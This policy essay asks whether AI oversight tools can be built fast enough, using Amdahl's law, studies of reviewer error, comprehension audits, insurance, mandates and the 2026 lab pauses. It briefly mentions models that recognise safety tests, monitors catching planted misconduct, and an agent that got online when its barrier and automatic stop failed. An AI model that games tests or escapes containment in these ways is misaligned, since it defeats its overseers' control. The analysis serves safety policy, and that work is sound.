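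Safety research has no equivalent of that checker. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests, it may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason safety research may be harder to accelerate than capability research. An automated researcher with a flawed measure of safety could quickly produce many methods that raise a model's score without making the model safer.

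A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI can't speed up a share $s$ of it because people have to do that part. AI does the remaining $1-s$ at $k$ times the old speed. The project now takes $s + (1-s)/k$, so the total speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{k}} < \frac{1}{s}.$$

As $k$ grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed $1/s$. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If human validation makes up a fifth of the work, the project can never go more than five times as fast.

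| Share that people must do | Rest goes 10 times as fast | Rest goes 100 times as fast | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the middle row, raising the AI speedup from 10 to 100 times makes the project only about a third faster. Cutting the human share from 20 to 5 percent would speed it up much more.

Even if AI can speed up safety work by at most five times, that would help a great deal. Suppose a monitor sized for today's demand takes 20 months to build, including four months of human validation. If demand for oversight doubles every four months, the monitor would cover 3 percent of demand when finished. If AI cut the other 16 months to almost nothing, the monitor would be ready in four months and cover half. But this assumes that demand grows no faster than before. Capability research also has bottlenecks, such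 as the computing power for large experiments, but if its speedup limit is ten while the limit for safety is five, the ratio $c/g$ could reach two. The monitor would then cover only about 0.1 percent of demand.

The human share can also change. If people take twice as long to validate AI-written work as work by their colleagues, validation grows from one fifth to two fifths of the original time, and the maximum speedup falls from 5 times to 2.5. A developer can shorten validation by hiring more reviewers if the reviewers can split the work.

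The search for software flaws already shows the bottleneck. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic said that verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the slow part. On its public dashboard, Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many other bugs that they haven't yet had the capacity to report.

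Claude Mythos's own severity ratings weren't a reliable guide to which bugs to start with. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the model misjudged the severity of 14 bugs in a set of 27, and overstated it for 13 of those. Checking software bugs is also much easier than checking whether a model is hiding its aims, because an expert can usually establish whether a bug is real.

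### Who checks the AI that does the checking?

The obvious way to reduce the human share is to let AI do more of the validation. This works well for formal proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). The checker is a small program that people have verified, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof. They still have to confirm that the proof is about the right property.

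Where checking takes judgement, one AI system can review another's work only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a fraction $p$ of dangerous actions, and that $\phi$ is the correlation between their mistakes. They both miss

$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p).$$

If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of problems, only 1 percent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but all 10 percent do when the second reviewer is an exact copy of the first.

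Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this correlation. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to oversight, such as whether a model was deceiving someone or an agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between the mistakes of two AI models, one from Anthropic's Sonnet series and one from Google's Gemini series, was 0.60. Between people and a model it was 0.41. In the example above, a second AI model would therefore leave 6.4 percent undetected and a person 4.7 percent. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real questions were much harder than a 10 percent error rate implies. But they suggest that a human reviewer would catch some mistakes that another model would miss, even if the person is no more accurate.

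Shi and colleagues hoped to exploit this difference by combining the two kinds of judgement. The table compares the Sonnet model with the most common answer among three people who worked without AI help.

| Share of questions | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3 percent of questions and the people on 62.5 percent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right on 78.0 percent. Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice based on how confident the person and the AI were, across 260 combinations of data and settings. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than relying on whichever of the two was better overall.

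Giving people AI help before they answered made them agree with the model more often, including when it was wrong. The model either offered three possible answers with reasons or divided the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. On questions that the model got wrong, people's accuracy dropped from about 37 percent without help to about 21 percent with it. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also did better on questions that the model got right. A developer that tracked only overall accuracy would miss the loss, even though human reviewers are there to catch the model's mistakes.

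The raters came from an online work platform, so experts might have resisted bad advice better. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which their screening models scored below 70 percent, which gave people more mistakes to correct than easier work would. They describe the comparison between helped and unhelped raters as observational, so the help may not explain all of the drop. The study shows that people could correct an appreciable share of AI mistakes, but there is not yet a dependable way to get them to do so.

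### Testing whether people still understand the work

A human check also does little good if the reviewer no longer understands the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects signs that this is happening. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said he barely looked at raw code.

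Anecdotes like these can't show how common the problem is, so Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects. Contributors were producing more code, while people were writing fewer review comments per line. Code from automated accounts that submit in bulk received far fewer comments per line still. Fewer comments might mean that the code had improved or that reviewers had switched to automated tools. But in randomised experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors.

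Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, similar to a doctoral oral exam. An auditor independent of the research team picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it. The people responsible for the work must then explain it without help from AI. They need to thoroughly understand its design, how the code behaves and how the work was produced, and be quite familiar with the results. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each important part.

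When a piece of work fails an audit, the team must stop developing it, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Here the proposal goes further than Chan and colleagues' measurements, which can reveal a problem but don't determine when a developer has to stop.

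These audits take up people's time, so they increase the share $s$ that AI can't speed up. Sampling keeps the cost down. If a team doesn't understand a fifth of its work and the auditor examines 20 randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one that it doesn't understand is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99.$$

But if only one piece in 1,000 is a problem, examining 20 will find it 2 percent of the time. Comprehension audits could therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but would usually miss a single dangerous change that nobody understood.

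The audit is so far only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that makes continued work depend on such evidence. They found thinner review in open-source projects but have not shown that audits would reverse it. They expect people to study their work more carefully if they might have to explain it, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. The audit also deliberately requires little understanding of a model's internal workings. Contributors would have to explain a model's behavior only as far as anyone in the industry can, so a team could pass with full marks without anyone knowing the aims of the model it trained.

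## What has shortened such delays on purpose, and could it work for AI?

A developer that introduced comprehension audits would slow its own research, and neither customers nor the law would currently reward it. Governments have faced the same problem with earlier safety inventions. They have responded by making harm expensive, requiring performance that no existing product could deliver, promising to buy an invention before it existed, and funding research and common standards. Each has shortened a delay at least once, but under conditions that AI oversight only partly meets.

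### Making harm costly

Workers' compensation led large American factories to put guards on their machines by making employers pay for every injury. The law didn't have to specify how to build a guard, because injuries were obvious, nobody doubted whose machine had caused them, and employers could usually pay.

An AI developer might be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, but would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion. Society's expected loss is $500 million a year, while the developer's is $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would be worth the money to society, but the developer would lose money on it.

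Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law made the developer carry $300 billion of cover, an insurer would charge at least $300 million a year without the safeguard and could charge far less with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to take care when the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than the lost care causes. The insurer can monitor its clients, match each premium to the client's risk, make the client pay part of any loss, or refuse cover.

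Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit outsiders, since customers already punish ordinary product faults. The proposal is a narrow legal duty on a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. They would preferably do so through a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own together. Trout would not let a developer meet the duty by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.)

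American nuclear power has an arrangement of this kind. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to buy as much private insurance as the market offered, and the government covered damage above that. Since Congress amended the law in 1975, the owners of all other reactors can be charged when one has a serious accident, so each owner has a financial interest in how its competitors run their plants.

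The insurance market is mostly moving away from covering AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude generative AI harms from American commercial liability policies, and reports that insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that states have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. A company without cover still has to pay for harm its AI agents cause, but no insurer has a reason to inspect those agents.

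Insurers are retreating mainly because AI losses could all happen at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the expected cost is the same, but there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion bill. *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes any that could be widespread. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion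 copyright settlement.

For smaller losses, a few insurers are doing what the British boiler insurers did. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Insurance against hacking is a recent precedent. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes how insurers send applicants a long questionnaire about their security and charge less to those with good safeguards. But a questionnaire is weaker than an inspection, and Trout notes that critics have found insurers encouraging box-ticking and underpricing risks to win customers.

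Liability therefore suits the company with the billing agent fairly well, because its losses would be moderate and the agent's logs would usually show what happened. But if the agent damages another company's system and nobody traces the damage back, nobody will bring a claim. The law is also patchy. The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and don't require victims to prove negligence, but they compensate people rather than businesses. They are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

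### Requiring what no product can yet do

In the 1950s, an elected official in Los Angeles County wanted to make carmakers install smog-control devices. The county's lawyers told him he couldn't until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers could therefore delay the requirement by not perfecting the device. According to MIT OpenCourseWare notes, the US Justice Department sued them in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to keep clean technology off the market, and the companies settled that year.

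In 1970, Congress set emissions limits for cars before anyone knew how to meet them. Amendments to the Clean Air Act required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons by 1975. The National Research Council calls such a rule technology-forcing because it sets a limit and a deadline but leaves the method open, when the necessary technology has worked at most in experiments or pilot projects. A company that could not comply could not sell cars, so carmakers could no longer save money by waiting. Any supplier that solved the problem had a guaranteed market, because every carmaker needed the solution at the same time.

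The solution was the catalytic converter, a unit in the exhaust system in which precious metals help turn pollutants into less harmful gases. The National Research Council gives its share of new American cars and other light vehicles:

| Model year | No catalyst | Two-way catalyst | Three-way catalyst or fuel injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1975 | 16.7% | 80.7% | 2.4% |
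| 1980 | 0% | 94.4% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | 0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

Two-way catalysts dealt with hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The later three-way catalyst also dealt with nitrogen oxides, but it works only if a sensor and an onboard computer keep the mix of air and fuel within a very narrow range. The government had to postpone the full 90 percent cut, but carmakers still went from no catalysts to catalysts on four-fifths of new cars in a single model year. Lead in petrol ruined the catalysts, so the government also had to get unleaded petrol into filling stations. Otherwise, oil companies and carmakers could have waited for each other to act first, much as the motor manufacturer and the toolmaker did.

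There is evidence that the law brought forward inventions as well as sales. Legal Planet's *Weakening vehicle standards ignores decades of successful innovation* (2018) reports that patents for emission controls surged each time the standards became stricter. Patents are an imperfect measure because many cover trivial changes, but the cars themselves also improved. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that today's new cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970.

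California's next attempt was less successful. In 1990 the state required the seven largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the cars they sold there emission-free in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice that meant battery cars, but batteries were then too heavy and expensive for carmakers to offer a useful range at a price many people would pay. In 1996 the regulator dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and it later let carmakers meet much of the 2003 quota with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. Electric cars did not pass 10 percent of new car sales in California until the early 2020s.

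The Californian target was even easier to measure than the federal one, because anyone can check whether a car has an exhaust pipe. It failed because the technology it required was too far off. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, and adding one raised a car's price modestly and left the rest of the car unchanged. Battery costs, however, had to fall by a large factor. Regulators could not have known exactly how far off either technology was, but a working prototype suggested that a technology was close.

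By that test, some oversight tools are ready for a technology-forcing rule. A law could require developers to halt any agent within a minute of deciding to, since OpenAI's central stop already takes only 35 seconds. It could also require live monitoring of every agent that can reach the internet. Audits that rule out deception by the developer and tests that detect hidden aims are more like the battery car of 1990, because nobody has a prototype of either that could support a deadline.

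American law has not gone this far. The state laws on frontier AI set no minimum rate at which monitors must catch misconduct. In October 2026 three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They include monitoring agents for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. These are the right subjects for a performance standard, but the practices are voluntary and leave the details to developers.

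### Promising to buy the result

Once a company has paid to develop a vaccine for poor countries and build a factory, governments and charities can push the price down to the cost of production, because the company is better off selling at that price than not selling at all. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before the company invests, to pay a higher price for a product that meets a stated specification.

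In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for such a commitment, to buy vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Under the scheme, which opened in 2009, companies agreed to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each, and the fund added $3.50 a dose on early deliveries. Each company's share of the fund matched its share of the target of 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to 30 million a year could collect 15 percent, or $225 million. That was enough to add $3.50 to about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of its ten-year total. The company got much of its investment back early, and countries got a low price for years afterwards.

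The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, two of whom had helped develop the idea, reported in 2020 that the pneumococcal vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which reached the same countries without such a promise. Pneumococcal vaccination in those countries caught up with the global rate nearly five years faster than rotavirus vaccination did. This is evidence only about adoption, because Pfizer and GSK had almost finished their vaccines when the scheme opened and would have sold them in rich countries anyway.

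Operation Warp Speed did help with invention. The American government announced it in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines, with a budget that reached about $18 billion that year. The government ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and for most of the companies it also paid for trials and factories in advance, so manufacturers could build production lines during the trials instead of afterwards. If a trial takes eight months and a factory twelve, doing both at once takes twelve months rather than twenty, at the risk of building a factory for a vaccine that fails.

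The government also supported six vaccines instead of picking one. If each candidate has a 30 percent chance of success and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88.$$

Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest, had taken about four years. Two of the programme's six vaccines were in use by the end of the year, and two never received American authorisation. The programme's goal was 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month. The programme was also not responsible for all the time saved. Researchers had worked on the underlying methods for decades, Pfizer accepted a $1.95 billion order but no federal money for development, and the virus was so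 widespread that the trials quickly recorded enough infections to test whether the vaccines worked.

For AI, this approach could hedge against the loss of readable reasoning. Several groups are working on ways to read a model's internal computations. A government could pay for all the serious candidates now, before anyone knows which will work, and promise to buy whichever succeeds. But it would have to specify what counts as success. Researchers can test a vaccine by counting how many people fall ill in each trial group, but they have no comparable measure for a method meant to reveal a model's goals.

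A purchase promise would be easier to write for tools that ordinary companies need, such as a monitor that works with any developer's agents, than for tools that frontier developers need, since they build most of their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, propose a step in this direction. AISI would help define what the government needs when it buys AI testing for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify companies that meet the requirements. Britain also has an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems. Neither the certification nor the fund commits anyone to buy, though, because certification only makes a sale more likely and the fund pays for development.

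### Public research and shared standards

Governments can also do the work themselves or organise it. By the late 1990s the American standard for encrypting data was too weak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for a replacement in 1997, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine that broke the old standard in 56 hours. Cryptographers from around the world submitted 15 designs and spent the next few years attacking one another's. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and made it the federal standard in 2001. The invention lag was about four years, and anyone could use the new standard for free.

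Adoption took much longer, because a good, free standard didn't make anyone replace equipment that still worked. A patched version of the old cipher stayed in payment systems and other equipment, and NIST allowed it for new encryption until the end of 2023.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is trying several of the same things for AI oversight. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* calls the institute the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, and gives turning findings into standards as one of its aims. Its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with about £15 million from public and private funders, pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under control. AISI also gives away its tools, including its testing software, Inspect. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh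 and Camilleri. A new testing company can start with Inspect instead of building its own system, and groups that use it can compare results more easily.

Standards are at an earlier stage. UK AISI reports that a network of ten such institutes finished its first joint guidance document in July 2026. In October, AISI began a programme to work out with developers which technical practices they most urgently need. AISI hopes the practices could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements.

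Public research needs access to what it studies, and AISI can lose that access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but AISI had no legal power to demand it. The Commons committee wants to give it that power. NIST could run its competition without such a power because a cipher is a few pages of mathematics that anybody can try to break.

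The research workforce is also small. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that organisations working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. He counted organisation by organisation, so he probably missed many academics and people who do some safety work in other jobs. A much larger British figure of 12,500 jobs covers AI assurance, a commercial industry that includes testing, certification and advice, so it is a poor measure of the research workforce. Spending is harder to establish because developers don't usually separate safety from other research in their accounts.

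McAleese earlier estimated that the field had about 400 people in 2022, 300 of them in technical work. The whole field has therefore doubled about every two years and the technical part about every three, while demand for oversight may be doubling every four to eight months. Hiring alone won't keep up, though AI can make each researcher more productive.

### Can anyone measure success?

Warp Speed and the Clean Air Act both tied success to a number that outsiders could check. Insurers need one too, because they can't reward a safeguard whose effect they can't estimate. Monitoring generally doesn't have such a number yet. AISI wrote in December 2026 that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood. But some things a contract or law might require are easy to measure.

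| Possible target | Can outsiders measure it? | Is it hard to fake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time between a decision to stop an agent and the stop | Yes | Yes, with surprise drills |
| Share of agents' work under live monitoring | Yes, from internal records | Only if the auditor sees all the records |
| Proof that containment software has no memory errors | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes, but the property is narrow |
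| Share of planted misconduct that a monitor catches | Yes, in tests | Partly, as real misconduct may look different |
| Absence of hidden aims in a model | No | No |

Catch rates are the important middle case. Suppose a government promises to buy any monitor that catches at least 190 of 200 planted acts of misconduct. A monitor whose true catch rate is only 90 percent would have about a 0.8 percent chance of passing by luck. If 50 companies entered such monitors, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in three. A second round with fresh cases would remove nearly all the monitors that passed by luck. But if every case came from the same narrow idea of misconduct, a second round would not show whether the monitors miss other kinds.

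Car regulators have faced a similar weakness. A manufacturer must submit test results before a model goes on sale. Regulators later test cars taken from ordinary owners, and manufacturers must do the same at mileages from 10,000 to about 100,000. Regulators can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. Volkswagen software that recognised laboratory tests still got past them for years, until researchers measured the exhaust of cars as they were driven. The nearest equivalent for AI is to plant misconduct in a developer's live systems without warning the staff who watch the alerts. That makes a catch rate considerably harder to fake, although a capable agent might still tell a planted task from a real one.

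Public research depends less than the other approaches on already having a target, and it can produce the measure they need. AISI's work on how to test monitors may therefore matter more than any single tool it releases.

### Three objections

Some people worry that safety research also advances capability, as it has before. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it helped turn language models into products with hundreds of millions of users. A reliable monitor could likewise let companies give agents more work.

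The reply is that funding safety work can still speed up safety research by a much larger proportion than capability research. Suppose the world does 10 units of safety research and 1,000 units of capability research, and a government pays for another 10 units of safety work, a fifth of which also helps capability. Safety research doubles, while capability research gains the equivalent of 2 units, or 0.2 percent. Whether oversight catches up depends on the ratio of the two speeds, so the funding helps. It would do harm only if the work had very large side effects on capability, as training from human feedback probably did. Funders can favour work with smaller side effects, such as better containment, tests of monitors and audit methods.

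Another worry is that rules will lock in poor methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the British government describes avoiding rigid rules as part of its approach. A hypothetical 2024 law requiring developers to monitor models' readable reasoning could be useless by 2028 if models no longer produced any.

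The Clean Air Act avoided this by limiting emissions rather than prescribing a device, so carmakers could move from two-way to three-way catalysts without a new law on catalysts. A rule that set a catch rate for AI monitors would leave developers equally free to change them. But this approach works only where someone can measure performance. Otherwise the rule has to name a method, and it should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. Voluntary guidance is easier to revise, but developers can ignore it.

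Visible safeguards may also encourage people to take more risks. Air brakes, for example, let railways run longer and faster trains. If a monitor halves the chance that any one AI agent does serious damage, and the company responds by running three times as many agents, the expected damage rises by half.

Seat belts are the best-studied case. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of new safety equipment by driving more dangerously. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws had reduced deaths, with no significant sign of riskier driving. That is only partly reassuring for AI, because drivers don't buy more cars when they get seat belts, whereas a company with a monitor may well use more agents, since that is often why it bought the monitor. The sensible response is to expand agents' use or freedom only after the monitor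 has caught planted misconduct under the new conditions. Insurers could encourage this through their prices.

### Which approach suits which delay?

Judged only by historical results, Warp Speed and the Clean Air Act have the best claim to have shortened an invention lag. But both had a clear specification and a promising technology, which the hardest oversight tools lack. The ranking below accounts for this difference, with 1 as the most promising.

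| Approach | Rank for invention lag | Rank for adoption lag | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public research and shared standards | 1 | 4 | Can start without a target, but developers may ignore the results |
| Promising to buy the result | 2 | 3 | Worked for vaccines, but needs a specification |
| Requiring performance | 3 | 1 | Put catalysts on four-fifths of new cars in one model year, but failed where batteries were too far off |
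| Liability and insurance | 4 | 2 | Spread boiler inspection and machine guards, but insurers are withdrawing from AI |

The ranking for adoption is firmer than the ranking for invention. Requirements also worked for railway couplers, and most of the oversight tools that developers left unused in 2026 were ones that a rule could describe and an auditor could check. Liability comes second because it works well for moderate, traceable losses, but it would drop to last for catastrophes unless governments required insurance along the lines Trout proposes. The ranking for invention is closer to a guess. Liability led to some new safety devices in factories, but only after employers had a steady record of injuries to learn from, and a similar record for AI catastrophes would require many of them to happen. If researchers produced a trustworthy measure of what monitors miss, purchase promises and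 performance requirements would become much stronger, and either could overtake public research in the ranking.

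## Would slowing capability let oversight catch up?

Funding, purchase promises and mandates are meant to deliver an oversight tool sooner. A developer or a government can also slow the capabilities that the tool has to govern, so that less demand for it builds up before it is ready.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology, but thought that people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and therefore in what order. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted defences against advanced nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, to be in place before many independent groups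 could use it as a weapon.

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea more fully in *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology makes the risky technology less dangerous, as a monitor does for the billing agent. A defensive technology protects whatever the risky one might harm, as better security would for other companies whose servers the agent could reach. A substitute gives much the same benefit with less risk. For instance, an ordinary migration program that follows fixed instructions might move the billing database without an agent. The paper's main precedent is energy, where governments have favoured low-emission sources over coal. The approach works only if someone can tell in advance which technologies are risky and can change how soon they arrive.

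### What the pauses of 2026 were for

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It cited the incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

On 20 September, the barrier and the automatic stop both failed when an agent got online. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The obvious work for those eleven days was to repair both safeguards. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered early guidelines but called full safety cases an aspiration.

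OpenAI says much of the repair was in place by November, including the offline training environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Most of this work involved adopting existing measures rather than inventing new ones, and a pause of days or weeks can be long enough for that.

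Anthropic's delay is longer, and its results are not yet known. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Neither is an oversight tool, though a better-aligned model needs less oversight.

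Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. This less noticed measure was aimed more directly at oversight, since limiting use immediately reduces the need for it, whereas delaying a training run affects only a model that nobody is using yet.

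Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to alignment and other safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A hundred people working for six weeks put in nearly twelve person-years. They are also equal to about a sixth of the 600 people McAleese counted in technical safety research worldwide in 2025. They will need time to learn the new work, but if they stay after January, the transfer could easily do more for safety than the delay. Amodei has said Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

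Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full, and the wording doesn't forbid using the model for safety research during those two weeks. This is differential technological development on a small scale, because safety researchers can use the better model first. If Anthropic trained such a model every two months, safety researchers would have this advantage about a quarter of the time.

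### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that staff can keep running experiments, improving their training methods and refining existing models during the delay. When they start pretraining in January, they can use everything they have learned since November, so the model should be better than one started in November.

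What Anthropic mainly loses is the help the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks. If $p$ is the length of the delay and $x$ is the fraction of research progress lost during it, the setback is roughly

$$p \times x.$$

With $p = 42$ days, a setback of two to three days means $x$ is between 5 and 7 percent. This calculation helps interpret the estimate, but the project's actual model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

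Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and he may also be right, because he is talking about a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

A waiting period has a larger effect when it applies to every new model, because each model helps build the next and the lost help adds up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They found that even a 60-day wait has a limited effect, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable. Restricting computing power would slow the research itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,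 Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's computing power.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
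| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and Larsen and Dean published their proposal through the project. The project also wants a far longer slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but their order is plausible, because a measure that leaves research running should delay progress less than one that restricts it.

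### A pause compared with a faster tool

Suppose that engineers need $L$ months to build and install an oversight tool sized for today's demand, which doubles every $d$ months. If growth in demand stops completely for $p$ months along the way, the tool covers a share of

$$2^{-(L-p)/d}$$

when it arrives. If the engineers instead finish $p$ months early and nobody pauses, the share is exactly the same. The two options differ in what happens before the tool arrives. The table uses a 12-month tool, demand that doubles every six months, and a pause or saving of six weeks. The last column counts the checks missed before the tool arrives, in multiples of the first month's demand at its starting rate.

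| | Share covered on arrival | Checks missed before arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause, no saving | 25% | 26 |
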